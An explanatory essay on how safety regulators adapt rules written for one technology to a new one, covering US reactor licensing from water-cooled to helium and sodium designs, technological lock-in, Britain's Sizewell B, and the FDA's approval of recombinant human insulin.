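# How safety regulators built around one technology handle the next one

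## How a safety rule comes to assume one technology

Safety regulators are government agencies that decide whether hazardous products may go into use, and on what conditions. In the United States, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses reactors, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves medicines and medical devices, and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies aircraft. Each agency writes its rules, decides which tests count as evidence and hires specialists with existing products in mind. Eventually a company brings a product that does the same job in a different way, and the agency has to judge it using rules, tests and specialists chosen for the older technology. Regulators have faced this problem repeatedly since the 1950s, and the institutes that governments have founded since 2023 to test artificial intelligence (AI) now face it too. The cases differ in how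 the agency coped, how long it took, and how much delay or harm resulted.

A US reactor rule shows the problem on a small scale. Most power reactors use ordinary water, called light water, to cool the fuel. The fuel keeps producing heat if a large pipe breaks and the water escapes, so the plant needs a back-up supply. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Acceptance criteria for emergency core cooling systems for light-water nuclear power reactors* requires one for every such reactor "fueled with uranium oxide pellets within cylindrical zircaloy or ZIRLO cladding". Cladding is the thin metal tube around the fuel, and zircaloy and ZIRLO are zirconium alloys. In calculations of such an accident, the cladding may not get hotter than 2200 °F (about 1200 °C), and oxidation may not consume more than 17 per cent of its thickness at any point.

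These limits are based on how the metal cladding behaves. According to a later NRC paper, the commission that licensed US reactors in 1973 reasoned that cladding that stayed ductile was the best guarantee that water could still cool the core. A reactor that dissolves its fuel in molten salt has no cladding, so the 2200 °F limit on cladding temperature cannot apply to it.

For safety purposes, a technical paradigm is a way of building a class of products with its own design methods, ways of failing and accepted evidence of safety. The cooling rule is written for a design that uses water and zirconium tubes, a failure in which a pipe breaks, and evidence from a computer calculation that engineers compare with experiments. An improvement within the paradigm needs only a small change to the rule, such as adding the name of a new alloy, but a fuel without a metal tube needs a different rule.

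### Where a paradigm settles

Assumptions about one technology can become established in a regulator's statute, binding rules, accepted means of compliance, and staff, along with the staff's test data and computer codes.

Statutes are the hardest texts to amend because only the legislature can change them. But their wording is often broad enough to cover new products, and an amendment can force changes to everything written under the statute. Congress forced such a change for reactors in 2019, when it directed the NRC to write a licensing framework for any type of reactor by the end of 2027. The agency finished in March 2026, according to Nuclear News' *NRC unveils Part 53 final rule* (2026).

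An agency can change a binding rule on its own authority, but it normally has to publish a proposal, take comments and answer them. This can take decades even when the technology stays the same. In December 1998 the NRC had an options paper on revising its reactor rules. In March 2014 its *Performance-Based Emergency Core Cooling Systems Cladding Acceptance Criteria* proposed new cooling criteria because research had found new mechanisms by which zirconium cladding turns brittle. A preliminary draft of the final rule followed. In August 2022 Ralph O. Meyer petitioned the NRC to drop the temperature and oxidation limits. The rule in force in July 2026 still had both limits and had last been amended in August 2007.

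The accepted means of compliance sit below the rules. They are the standards and calculation methods that the agency already takes as proof that a product meets a rule. Staff can often accept a new method without rulemaking, so this layer is easy to change in principle, but the applicant bears the expense. Under the cooling rule, a company must use an "acceptable evaluation model", which covers the computer programs, the mathematical models in them and the values of their parameters. If a change or an error moves the calculated peak temperature by more than 50 °F, the company has to report it within 30 days and propose a schedule for reanalysis or other action. Companies therefore have good reason to leave an accepted model alone, and any company without one has to produce the experimental comparisons to support a new one.

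Staff knowledge can be the slowest layer to change, because no legal procedure governs it. In World Nuclear News' *Overhaul of nuclear regulations needed, conference hears*, Rumina Velshi, a former head of the Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission, explained that licensees start paying a regulator only once an application arrives, which is late to begin hiring people who understand it. Her agency therefore asked the power company to advance the money for its review. Velshi still considered the change of mindset a bigger challenge than the technology or the rules. The Breakthrough Institute, which argues for nuclear power, writes in *Advanced Nuclear is Good for the World* that some FAA officials were slow to accept composite materials in aircraft because they knew aluminium so well. The essay names no aircraft, so it is weak evidence, but it fits Velshi's account.

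### One hazard, written three ways

Rules differ in how much of a paradigm they carry. Take one hazard, a reactor core that overheats and releases radioactive material.

A prescriptive rule names the features or procedures that a product must have. An example is "Every light-water reactor must have an emergency core cooling system." An inspector can easily check compliance with this rule, but it is no help in regulating a reactor that doesn't need such a system.

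A performance-based rule sets a result and leaves the method to the applicant. A rule that the cladding must not exceed 2200 °F, for example, lets the designer choose the pumps and tanks, but it still assumes that the fuel has cladding. The NRC's 2014 proposal had "performance-based" in its title but applied only to light-water reactors.

A technology-neutral rule sets a result that makes sense for any product with the same purpose. The NRC's new Part 53 framework contains one in *Safety criteria for design-basis accidents*, a section of the Code of Federal Regulations. A person at the boundary of the exclusion area around the plant must not receive more than 25 rem (250 millisieverts) of radiation in any two-hour period after a release begins. The limit applies to water-cooled, gas-cooled and molten salt reactors.

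Technology-neutral wording makes compliance harder to prove. To check a water-cooled design against the 2200 °F limit, an engineer can run a calculation that the agency has seen many times. To check an unfamiliar design against the 25 rem criterion, the engineer has to decide which accidents to consider, then trace the radioactive material out of the fuel, through the building and into the air. The agency's staff must judge every step. A rule can therefore drop all mention of the old technology while the agency's computer codes and staff experience are still based on it.

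Some lawyers would still favor general wording. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) warns that rushing to govern new technology may sacrifice the law's durability and generality. That argument works best for courts, which apply a general duty after someone has been harmed. A licensing agency decides beforehand, and a general duty doesn't specify which test the agency should require.

### What a regulator can do when a product does not fit

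An agency facing a misfit has roughly seven options, and it can combine them.

- Stretch the old category. Since the 1980s the FDA has largely treated medical software like tangible devices, as the legal scholar Nathan Cortez, in *Digital Health and Regulatory Experimentation at the FDA*, describes. Kim (2026) calls this a category error and makes the same charge about AI.
- Grant an exemption, which is permission not to meet a rule that does not suit the product. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Acceptance criteria for fracture prevention measures for lightwater nuclear power reactors* provides for this openly.
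- Add a special condition, an extra requirement for one aircraft design whose novel feature the general rules do not cover.
- Issue guidance, which tells companies what the agency expects without binding them.
- Write a new rule. Developers can use Part 53 for gas-cooled or molten-salt reactors without asking for numerous exemptions, as Nuclear Engineering International (2026) reported.
- Create a new office, with staff who know the new technology.
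- Refuse the product, or let the application wait.

Regulating a new technology through exemptions puts the burden on the newcomer, who must argue for each one separately. Stretching an existing category to cover the technology spares the newcomer that work but may miss a hazard that the old products never had. *Regulating Business Innovation as Policy Disruption* (Biber, Light and colleagues, 2017) recommends that regulators aim by default to be neutral between incumbents and innovators. According to the Breakthrough Institute, regulators' incentives work against this neutrality, because Congress may summon an agency over an accident at a plant it approved but never over a plant that nobody built.

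### Lock-in

Even with all these options open, the established technology has an advantage that grows with time. Economists call the result lock-in, meaning that past investment in one technology makes switching costly even when another would serve as well or better. W. Brian Arthur's *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983) provides the standard model.

Buyers arrive one at a time, in random order, and each commits to technology A or B. Half naturally prefer A and half prefer B. Each technology also has increasing returns, meaning that it benefits a buyer more when more people have already adopted it, because use brings experience and better versions.

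Suppose a buyer gets 10 points from the technology it prefers and 5 from the other, plus 2 points for each earlier buyer of the one it picks. If A is two buyers ahead, someone who prefers B compares 10 points for B with 5 + 4 = 9 for A and picks B. Once A is three buyers ahead, the comparison is 10 against 5 + 6 = 11, so even this buyer picks A, as does everyone after. With these numbers, one technology gets three buyers ahead after nine purchases on average, and only the order in which buyers arrive determines which one.

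In *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns*, every later buyer chooses A once its lead exceeds (b − a)/s, where b and a are the payoffs that a B-lover gets from B and A before counting other adopters, and s is the gain per adopter. In this example the threshold is 5/2, so a lead of three is enough. A larger lead is harder to reverse. When A is ten buyers ahead, a B-lover gets 10 from B and 25 from A, so a subsidy for B of less than 15 points would change nobody's choice. A can win this way even if B would have become the better technology with the same experience.

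Licensing also produces increasing returns, because each approval leaves behind accepted codes, test data and experienced reviewers that make the next similar application cheaper. The BWRX-300, a small water-cooled reactor now under construction in Ontario, builds on the licensing basis of an earlier, larger design by the same company. An executive at the company told the conference where Velshi spoke that such choices ease the regulator's review. Water cooling also had early support from the US Navy, which developed it for submarines. Cowan (1990) argues in *Nuclear Power Reactors* that light water was entrenched by the time other reactor types were ready.

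The main critics of this literature are Liebowitz and Margolis, in *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*. They accept that the past constrains the present and that some choices look bad in hindsight, but they doubt that markets often make errors that people could have recognised and corrected at a reasonable cost. In their view, if switching costs more than it gains, it is right to stay with the existing choice, even if the history is regrettable. By the same test, a safety rule that favours an old technology is a mistake only if a better arrangement was known and affordable. Their optimism about markets applies less well to regulators, because it relies partly on private parties finding ways to escape a bad standard when doing so is profitable, and an applicant for a reactor licence from the NRC cannot choose a different regulator.

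### Acting early, or planning to revise

If each approval strengthens the old paradigm, an agency's first response to a new one matters a good deal. In *Agency Threats*, the legal scholar Tim Wu argued that agencies should respond to disruptive products with guidance and warning letters, which are flexible and avoid writing a premature judgement into law. Cortez (2014) replies in *Regulating Disruptive Innovation* that these measures also become entrenched, leaving a weak default that agencies often reconsider only after a tragedy.

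The main case in *The Mobile Health Revolution?* (Cortez, 2014) is the FDA's handling of software. After several deaths involving the first software-run radiation machines, the agency published a draft software policy in 1987. It relied on that draft for eighteen years without finalising it, then withdrew it in 2005 without replacing it. Cortez contrasts this with the Federal Communications Commission, which also began with threats, in its case about the internet, but soon turned them into binding rules.

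Two agencies are weak evidence for a general pattern, and a binding software rule from 1987 might have aged badly. Cortez partly answers the second objection by suggesting that agencies worried about regulating too early can experiment with timing rules and other forms of enforcement. His argument is strongest against drafts that agencies never revisit.

Planned adaptation is an attempt to ensure that regulators revisit their rules. McCray, Oye and Petersen (2010), in *Planned adaptation in risk regulation*, use the term for programmes that commit in advance to re-evaluating a policy from scratch and systematically gather new evidence for that review. They examined 32 US initiatives for revising rules and found five that qualified: air pollution, aviation safety, drug safety, and the nutrition standards for humans and for animals. More than half of the 32 failed an earlier screen, because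 the researchers could not confirm that the initiative had happened or because it changed nothing of substance. One highway safety programme produced a series of reports on the effects of old rules, but its staff knew of no case where a report had led to a rule change.

Regular review has worked in the air pollution programme. Congress required the Environmental Protection Agency to review its standards every five years. The agency often ran late, and some reviews began only after lawsuits. Still, as evidence grew that smaller particles did more of the damage, the standard moved from total suspended soot and dust to particles under 10 micrometres and then to those under 2.5. This changed what the standard measured, which is the kind of change a new paradigm requires.

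Agencies rarely volunteer to revise their rules. McCray and colleagues report that agencies worry about enforcing a rule that may soon change, looking indecisive, and the cost of reopening old work. In the five prominent cases, the push came from outside the agency, and one body assessed the evidence while another decided whether to change the rule. Companies object because they want certainty. Morgan (2014) describes proposing that a standard for carbon capture and storage come up for revision every eight years, which alarmed an industry group. The group accepted the idea once it learned that existing operating licences would not change unless a major risk appeared.

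Most of this experience concerns new knowledge about a familiar hazard. A scheduled review helps with a new kind of product only if the reviewers ask both whether the old measure still applies and whether its value is right.

### Machine learning and the AI safety institutes

In machine learning, a computer adjusts a program, called a model, to fit examples, instead of a programmer writing out each step. In the neural networks behind today's AI, the model's behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers called weights, which are set during training. Training a language model begins with pretraining, the broadest stage, in which the model learns to predict large amounts of text. Later stages shape it for particular uses. Running the model on a new input is called inference. Developers measure training compute, the arithmetic used to train the model, separately from inference compute, the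 arithmetic used each time it runs. Because no person chose the weights one by one, a reviewer cannot trace a safety requirement to a line of code, and much of the evidence has to come from testing the finished model.

An AI safety institute is a government body that tests advanced AI models and researches their safety. Britain founded the first in 2023 and now calls it the AI Security Institute. Its US counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Both began without the power to license or ban a model, so assumptions about how developers build AI become fixed mainly in their test methods and staff.

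## Reactor rules written for water-cooled plants, 1954 to 1994

In 1954 Congress opened nuclear power to private companies. The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) both promoted and licensed the new industry until a 1974 law moved licensing to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). Nobody yet knew in 1954 which kind of reactor would make the cheapest electricity. Every power reactor needs a coolant to carry heat away from the fuel, and most need a moderator, a material that slows neutrons so they split uranium atoms more readily. In a light-water reactor, ordinary water does both jobs. Other designs used graphite or heavy water (water made with a heavier form of hydrogen) as the moderator, and a gas, liquid sodium or an organic liquid as the coolant. In the 1950s and 1960s the AEC's laboratories and their industrial partners built reactors using nearly all of these coolants.

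Early cost estimates did not clearly favour one reactor design. Cowan cites a 1954 survey by Theodore Stern in which a boiling-water reactor was cheapest, at 6.4 mills (tenths of a cent) per kilowatt-hour. The fast breeder, which has no moderator and makes plutonium fuel as it runs, came next at 6.5. Pressurised water, the other light-water design, cost 6.8, and a sodium-cooled graphite reactor cost 10.3. Stern warned that even the gap between 6.4 and 10.3 might lie within the margin of error.

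The US Navy tipped the choice between competing reactor designs towards water. Admiral Hyman Rickover, who ran its propulsion programme, tried both pressurised water and sodium as coolants. John Lindberg recounts in Nuclear Engineering International that the sodium reactor in the submarine USS Seawolf promised better performance but proved less reliable, and the Navy settled on water. When its plan for a nuclear aircraft carrier stalled, Rickover proposed a civilian power station at Shippingport, Pennsylvania, to keep working on a large reactor. The AEC wanted more research first but lost the argument. By the end of 1960 the country had launched 13 nuclear ships and had 33 more under construction. The Navy's two main contractors, Westinghouse and General Electric, had by then finished or begun eight power reactors in the United States and Europe.

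Utilities then ordered light-water reactors largely on promises. In 1963 General Electric offered the Oyster Creek plant in New Jersey at a fixed price that implied power at 4 mills per kilowatt-hour, 60 per cent below the costs the AEC had quoted a year earlier. American utilities ordered 13 stations between 1962 and 1965. In 1968 the largest light-water reactor that had operated for a full year produced 200 megawatts, while the average reactor ordered that year was to produce 926.

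Cowan also argues that light water was inferior to its rivals, which is harder to support than the claim that it had an early head start. Cowan's comparison of reactor reliability does not control for differences in national regulation. When each country counts as one observation, light water looks much better, though still worse than heavy water. In 1954, nobody choosing a reactor type had the data to tell whether light water was a mistake.

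### The rules followed the orders

The AEC first issued Part 50, its rules for licensing reactors, in 1956, with little engineering detail. Applicants wrote summaries of the hazards and committees evaluated them, with little knowledge of how materials changed under radiation or how coolants reacted with hot metal (Samanta, Diamond and Horak, 2020, *Regulatory history of non-light-water reactors in the U.S.*).

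The vague framework let the AEC license unusual reactors but also left room for poor judgement. In 1956 the AEC was considering a construction permit application for Fermi 1, a sodium-cooled fast reactor near Detroit, when its own safety advisers raised concerns. According to the Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2025), the AEC withheld their report from its congressional oversight committee and from the governor of Michigan, and the AEC's chairman attended the groundbreaking while the review was still under way. The AEC then issued a "conditional" permit. In 1966 a blockage cut off the coolant to two fuel assemblies, which partly melted. The owners repaired the damage and ran the plant until 1972.

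Detailed rules came after utilities had chosen water-cooled reactors. AEC staff drafted general design criteria in 1965, the agency published a proposal in 1967, and the final General Design Criteria became an appendix to Part 50 in 1971. The emergency cooling rule, which limited cladding temperature, followed at the end of 1973 after long public hearings. The size of the new plants made that rule urgent. The containment, the strong building around the reactor, could probably hold a melted core in a small plant, but the AEC could not rely on that in a plant of 1,000 megawatts. It therefore had to be confident that emergency cooling would prevent the core from melting.

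The General Design Criteria set minimum requirements for water-cooled plants "similar in design and location" to those that already had permits, and serve as guidance for other reactors. The developer of a helium-cooled reactor therefore needs no exemption from them, but must propose its own criteria and justify each departure to staff who know the water-cooled version.

### Three criteria and two other coolants

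The extent of the changes needed became clear only when the NRC reviewed the criteria one by one. Its *Guidance for Developing Principal Design Criteria for Non-Light-Water Reactors* (2018) covers all 55 criteria for two designs that the staff considered mature. For a small modular reactor cooled by helium, 16 of the criteria do not apply, 11 apply as written, and the staff reworded or merged the other 28. For a sodium-cooled fast reactor, 13 apply as written and the staff dropped none, but it had to add criteria for hazards that water does not pose.

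Regulators developed the rules for water-cooled reactors around the loss-of-coolant accident. The water is hot and under high pressure, so when a pipe breaks, much of it flashes into steam. Losing the water also stops the chain reaction, because the water is the moderator, but radioactive decay in the fuel still gives off enough heat to melt it.

The helium in a modular helium reactor does not boil, and the reactor can withstand an accident without it. The core is a large mass of graphite that heats slowly, and its fuel consists of tiny particles with ceramic coatings that hold their radioactive contents up to about 1,600 °C. Heat passes through the graphite to the steel vessel and then to its surroundings. The criteria for replacing lost coolant and for emergency core cooling therefore do not apply. The designer instead has to keep air and moisture away from the hot graphite and prevent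 hot helium from overheating metal parts.

Sodium stays liquid near atmospheric pressure, so a broken pipe leaks instead of erupting. But sodium burns in air and reacts violently with water, and in some fast reactors boiling sodium raises the power instead of reducing it. The 2018 guide adds criteria for keeping sodium away from water and for maintaining the inert gas above the sodium, since a leak may release the gas but not the sodium. Control-room staff also need protection from sodium aerosols.

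Containment is a second case where one word assumes a particular design. Criterion 16 requires an "essentially leaktight" barrier, which in a water-cooled plant means a massive building that can hold the steam from a broken pipe. A helium reactor releases no such steam, and its designers want the particle coatings, the graphite and the vessel to count as a "functional containment". If the NRC agrees, all eight criteria on containment buildings become irrelevant. The saving could be large, but safety would then depend on factories making billions of coated particles with very few defects, without a containment building as a backup.

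Sodium-cooled plants keep the containment building for a different reason, sodium fires. In one set of experiments, burning sodium spray raised the pressure in the containment above 3.5 bar within five seconds. The NRC's commissioners relaxed the leakage requirement in 1993, agreeing that the containment of an advanced reactor like PRISM, a sodium-cooled design, could leak as long as radiation doses outside stayed within the limits. They took far longer to decide about helium-cooled reactors. NRC staff reviewed a modular helium design in the late 1980s and raised the question of whether it needed a conventional containment. In April 2018 the guide still listed functional containment as a policy issue that might need the commissioners' approval.

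The single-failure criterion, the least visible of the three, requires a safety function to work even if any one component fails on top of the original accident. In a water-cooled plant the designer meets this with duplicates, such as a second pump and a second diesel generator. PRISM was to lose its leftover heat to air that flowed past the reactor vessel at all times, with no pump to start or valve to open. Such a design can pass the test easily because it has little to duplicate. But the test does not address the doubts about the design, which are whether the air will flow as calculated and whether dirt or damage could block its path. Evidence for passive safety has to come from experiments, such as one in 1986 at EBR-II, a government sodium reactor in Idaho. Engineers cut the coolant flow at full power with the automatic shutdown disabled, and the reactor's power fell without anyone intervening.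 In the 2018 guide, staff kept the single-failure requirement for the system that triggers a shutdown, but dropped the requirement for off-site electricity in designs whose safety functions do not need it.

### Helium plants: Peach Bottom and Fort St. Vrain

The AEC was reviewing the country's first helium-cooled power reactor, Peach Bottom 1 in Pennsylvania, before any of these criteria existed. AEC staff sent their report on the plant to the agency's safety advisers in October 1961, according to the NRC's *Past Non-Light Water Reactor Activities and Pre-application Safety Evaluation Reports*. The 40-megawatt plant started its chain reaction in March 1966 and ran until 1974. It was built to demonstrate that a gas-cooled reactor could make steam at 538 °C and use its fuel economically, and it did so.

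Fort St. Vrain in Colorado, at 330 megawatts, was meant to bring the technology to commercial size. The AEC licensed it under section 104(b) of the Atomic Energy Act, which covers research and development plants and requires the agency to regulate them as lightly as it safely can. The AEC believed the plant's operators could shut it down at once if a real safety problem arose. Many water-cooled plants from the 1960s held the same class of licence, but according to Samanta and colleagues, NRC staff interpreted Fort St. Vrain's in a way that gave it more flexibility than contemporaries with a full commercial licence.

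The flexibility allowed the plant to be licensed but left an incomplete record. A review of lessons from the two helium plants listed what later applicants would need to do properly, including keeping detailed records of how engineers made their calculations and measurements, with the uncertainties, and of how they reconciled the two. Applicants would also need a fire protection programme that showed how the plant would reach a safe shutdown, a consistent way to apply industry codes to new designs, and proof that cooling equipment would survive an earthquake or harsh conditions. Some of the gaps arose because the licence had not required the information.

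Fort St. Vrain entered commercial operation in July 1979 and ran, often badly, for about ten years. It closed after workers repairing a stuck pair of control rods found numerous cracks in the main steam pipework. The plant produced operating experience, but not the documented evidence a successor would have needed to rely on it.

### Sodium plants: Clinch River and PRISM

The government's Clinch River Breeder Reactor, a 350-megawatt sodium-cooled plant planned for Tennessee, went through a full licensing review, and NRC staff issued their safety evaluation in March 1983. The hardest question was about a core disruptive accident, which the rules for water-cooled plants did not anticipate. In this kind of accident, the fuel in a fast reactor like Clinch River melts and packs together, which can make the core more reactive and release a burst of energy that might damage the plant. In a water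 reactor, melting tends to stop the reaction because the fuel is already close to its most reactive arrangement during operation.

The staff had to decide whether the accident belonged in the design basis, the set of accidents that a plant's safety systems must be able to handle. They concluded that the plant could and must keep the accident out of the design basis, because the design criteria were so conservative. In effect, they required strict prevention instead of a plant that could withstand the worst case. The same assumption remained in the 2018 guide, which leaves it to the applicant to show that the accident lies beyond the design basis.

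Congress stopped funding the Clinch River reactor in late 1983. In January 1984 a licensing board resolved all the outstanding issues in the plant's favour, but it issued findings instead of a construction permit.

The NRC drew on this experience in its 1986 policy statement on advanced reactors. It invited designers to consult the agency before filing an application. It also said that an advanced reactor must protect the public at least as well as the light-water reactors of the time. The commissioners expected wider safety margins as well. Morgan Lewis' *NRC Launches Fresh Licensing Framework for New Reactors* (2026) lists the statement among the origins of Part 53, the agency's later framework for any type of reactor.

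The policy named no particular coolant, but it used water-cooled reactors as the standard for every design. The staff read "current" light-water reactors to mean the improved designs then under review, such as the advanced boiling water reactor, so a new design had to match plants that no American utility had yet built. Three designs cooled by helium or sodium entered the new process. A helium design reached a draft evaluation in 1989, the staff partly reviewed a sodium design called SAFR before its sponsors cancelled it, and the third design, PRISM, got furthest.

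PRISM was a Department of Energy concept for nine small sodium-cooled reactors on one site, each in its own underground silo, with a combined output of 1,395 megawatts. The NRC's *Preapplication Safety Evaluation Report for the Power Reactor Innovative Small Module (PRISM)*, published in February 1994, describes how staff reviewed the design. They started with the rules for light-water reactors, interpreted them where the wording did not fit, and wrote additional criteria where water-cooled plants offered no precedent.

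The staff found eight areas in which the PRISM design departed from water-reactor guidance, and judged it eligible for a departure in seven. The exception was the control room and the separate area from which operators could shut the plant down, where PRISM would have to meet the existing regulations. After the designers made revisions, the staff reported "no obvious impediments to licensing", but the review was preliminary, covered a conceptual design and approved nothing. The staff still expected research and testing before any licence. The government ended the programme later the same year, Power Magazine reports.

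### Were the rules to blame?

Between 1961 and 1994 the US regulator considered at least seven helium-cooled or sodium-cooled power reactor designs. It licensed three and refused none, and the others ended for financial or political reasons. Judging by this record, the rules did not cause the industry to settle on light water. Utilities had chosen it in the 1960s, several years before the General Design Criteria took effect.

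Cost explains much of what followed. General Atomic, the company behind Fort St. Vrain, sold larger helium plants to American utilities in the early 1970s, but every order was cancelled within a few years as growth in electricity demand slowed. The modular helium reactor of the 1980s was designed to stay cool without pumps, which limited a solid core to about 200 megawatts of heat. The designers expected that to be too little to compete, so they switched to a ring-shaped core, which could be larger. Foreign experience also supports the cost explanation. Germany closed its helium-cooled THTR-300 in 1989 after about four years, and France gave up the sodium-cooled Superphénix in 1997, though the NRC regulated neither plant.

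The rules still mattered because they could deter companies from applying at all, which a list of refusals would not show. PRISM's sponsors spent eight years in review and received an encouraging but non-binding report. A private company would have had to pay for that work, and then for a real application, without knowing which departures from the rules the NRC would accept. The National Academies' *Laying the Foundation for New and Advanced Nuclear Reactors* (2023) puts the applicant's cost for tests, analyses and documents at many hundreds of millions of dollars, and notes that the NRC may still find a feature unacceptable after the money is spent. The NRC has no record of the companies that decided not to apply for these reasons, so nobody can say how many there were.

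The NRC also passed up a chance to make licensing easier for reactors that aren't water-cooled. In 1989 it issued Part 52, a second licensing route that lets a company certify a standard design once and build it many times. Hogan Lovells' *New Study Helps Explain LWR Focus of US Regulatory Framework* summarises a history by one of the firm's lawyers and a member of the NRC's staff. According to that history, the agency accepted trade-offs that favoured improved light-water designs, while acknowledging that the prototype tests involved might be too expensive for other reactors. Owners of existing plants had little reason to object. According to the National Academies, they value stable requirements and have supported risk calculations mainly as a way to adjust the existing rules.

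Lindberg regards American-style prescriptive licensing as a formidable barrier, but concedes that neither governments nor utilities pushed for other reactors. The lack of demand seems to have mattered more than the rules. Without buyers, regulators would have licensed few helium- or sodium-cooled plants even under perfect rules, though the existing rules also made buyers less likely to appear.

### Britain and Sizewell B

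British regulators had the reverse problem of moving from gas-cooled reactors to water-cooled ones. Britain's first commercial reactors, from 1956, used graphite as the moderator and carbon dioxide as the coolant, as did the advanced gas-cooled reactors that followed. The Nuclear Installations Inspectorate, set up after the 1957 fire at the Windscale plutonium works, had worked mostly on gas-cooled reactors.

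Britain also regulated reactors differently. The law imposed a general duty to reduce risk as far as was reasonably practicable, and the operator had to convince inspectors that the plant was safe enough by presenting a safety case, a structured argument supported by evidence. In 1979 the Inspectorate published the principles its staff used to judge these cases. The principles set aims for the plant as a whole and did not list the equipment it must contain.

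In 1981 the Central Electricity Generating Board, the state-owned utility, applied to build a pressurised-water reactor at Sizewell in Suffolk, based on a standard Westinghouse design that the NRC had already licensed in the United States. Britain could consider the design without rewriting its nuclear law, but the Board had to make the case for it again in British terms. It increased the number of main emergency diesel generators from two to four. It also backed up the computer-based shutdown system with a second system built on different technology, in case the software had a fault.

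Experience with gas-cooled reactors led British experts to examine closely the steel vessel of the pressurised-water reactor, which American rules treated as settled. The later gas-cooled reactors sat inside thick concrete vessels held together by many steel cables, so one cable could snap without disaster. A pressurised-water reactor has a single steel vessel, and no emergency system can cope if it bursts. The metallurgist Alan Cottrell, a former chief scientific adviser to the government, publicly questioned whether inspectors could find every dangerous crack in the steel. An expert group under Walter Marshall studied the question twice, and the Board agreed to extra ultrasonic inspections and to independent checks that the inspection methods worked.

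The Inspectorate granted the licence in 1987, six years after the application, and the plant began supplying electricity in 1995. Much of the wait had little to do with the safety regulator. A public inquiry that covered cost and the need for the plant, as well as safety, opened in January 1983, and its report came out four years later. The government halted plans for more such reactors in 1989, when its attempt to privatise the industry exposed how expensive nuclear power was.

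Goal-setting regulation can accommodate an unfamiliar reactor, but Britain's method would not necessarily have saved PRISM. For Sizewell B's safety case, the Board could use Westinghouse's computer codes, a licensed American design and many years of operating data from similar plants. An American developer of a helium-cooled reactor in the same decade could draw on only one small demonstration plant and Fort St. Vrain.

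## Recombinant proteins reach a drug regulator, 1972 to 2020

When British inspectors reviewed Sizewell B, similar reactors had been running abroad for years. The FDA had a comparable advantage in May 1982, when the drug company Eli Lilly applied to sell human insulin made by bacteria. Doctors had treated diabetes with insulin from cattle and pigs since the 1920s, and only the way of making it was new. Lilly used recombinant DNA, a technique in which scientists insert genes into the DNA of another organism, here the bacterium *E. coli*. The FDA approved the product, Humulin, in under six months. Later proteins did not fit the FDA's rules as well, and the agency regulated insulin under the law for ordinary drugs until 2020.

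### Why it matters how a protein is made

Most ordinary medicines are small molecules. Aspirin has 21 atoms, and a chemist can work out where each one is. If two factories make aspirin by different methods and laboratory tests show the same structure and purity, patients get the same drug. A regulator can define the drug by its structure and largely let the company choose the method.

A protein is a long chain of amino acids folded into a particular shape. Insulin is small for a protein, but it has 51 amino acids and nearly 800 atoms. Erythropoietin, a hormone that makes the bone marrow produce red blood cells, has 165 amino acids and several sugar chains. Cells attach those sugars a little differently from one molecule to the next, so a batch is a mixture of slightly different molecules. A change in the cells, their nutrients or the purification steps can alter that mixture or the traces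 of cell material left in it.

The tests of the 1980s could not show whether two such mixtures of a complex protein were the same. Laboratories could separate the molecules and check the order of the amino acids, but they had to infer the folded shape from the protein's biological activity. BioPharm International's *Protein Therapeutics and the Regulation of Quality* (2007) describes how the FDA responded by tying the commercial product to the process that the company had used for its clinical trial batches. Under this approach, which specialists summarized as "the process is the product", the trial results applied to whatever the company made by that process.

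### Two laws for medicines

US law had already split medicines into two groups, for reasons unrelated to genetic engineering. In 1901 a horse that St. Louis used to produce diphtheria antitoxin developed tetanus, and its contaminated serum killed 13 children. Congress responded with the Biologics Control Act of 1902, which it folded into the Public Health Service Act in 1944. Under this system a company needed a licence for both its factory and its product, and officials could test samples of each batch before sale. These precautions were sensible because nobody could fully analyse a serum. Other medicines came under the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938, which required companies to show that a new drug was safe and, after a 1962 amendment, that it worked.

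The 1902 law covered viruses, serums, toxins, antitoxins and "analogous" products. Hormones also come from living tissue, but officials kept them out. In 1909 the assistant director of the government's Hygienic Laboratory advised against licensing extracts of animal glands, because few were useful and a licence would make them respectable. A 1947 regulation explicitly excluded hormones. Insulin, which Frederick Banting and Charles Best had extracted from the pancreas in 1921, was therefore legally a drug.

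Drug law did not fit insulin perfectly either, because insulin's strength varied from batch to batch. The University of Toronto had used its patent to check every batch before sale. According to FDA's *100 Years of Insulin*, Congress gave the FDA that job in December 1941, two days before the patent expired.

The National Institutes of Health (NIH), a research agency, administered the biologics law until 1972. Its Division of Biologics Standards did not require a biologic to be effective because it believed it lacked the legal power, although the department's lawyers told it several times that it had this power. *Problems Involving The Effectiveness Of Vaccines*, a 1972 report by Congress's auditors, the GAO, found that as a result, 75 of the 263 licensed biologics were not regarded as effective by most of the medical profession. The division had also released 130 batches of influenza vaccine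 that failed its own potency tests, out of 221 it tested between 1966 and 1968.

The auditors quoted a 1969 memo in which the division's director was "quite reluctant" to ask for the power to require effectiveness, because the request might help those who wanted to merge the division into the FDA. The merger went ahead anyway in July 1972. According to the National Library of Medicine, it was meant to resolve a tension between the division's roles as innovator and regulator. The division's scientists had developed an experimental rubella vaccine, and in 1969 the division licensed the first commercial ones. The Atomic Energy Commission had a similar conflict and lost its licensing role two years after the merger. From 1972 the FDA administered both laws, but a separate bureau within it still handled biologics.

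### Humulin, 1978 to 1982

In August 1978, scientists at Genentech and the City of Hope research centre made the first recombinant human insulin, about 20 billionths of a gram. Lilly signed an agreement to commercialise it the next day. Safety rules for recombinant research initially limited each fermentation to 10 litres, but in October 1979 an advisory committee let Lilly use 150 litres.

The FDA prepared well before Lilly applied. Two Lilly scientists, Chance and Frank, recall in *Research, Development, Production, and Safety of Biosynthetic Human Insulin* that the agency's drug bureau sponsored a conference on the technology in June 1980, and that the division responsible for hormones hired staff because it expected such products. The first volunteers received the insulin in London that July.

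Lilly submitted its application on 14 May 1982. The reviewers worried less about the insulin than about possible contaminants such as bacterial proteins, bacterial DNA or viruses that infect bacteria. The FDA's historian, Junod (2007), describes how agency and company scientists worked on these problems together in Lilly's production facilities. Lilly made the two chains of the insulin molecule in separate fermentations and joined them afterwards, so that an escaped bacterium could not make working insulin in someone's gut. It also chose a strain whose nutrient needs were too specific for it to live outside the laboratory.

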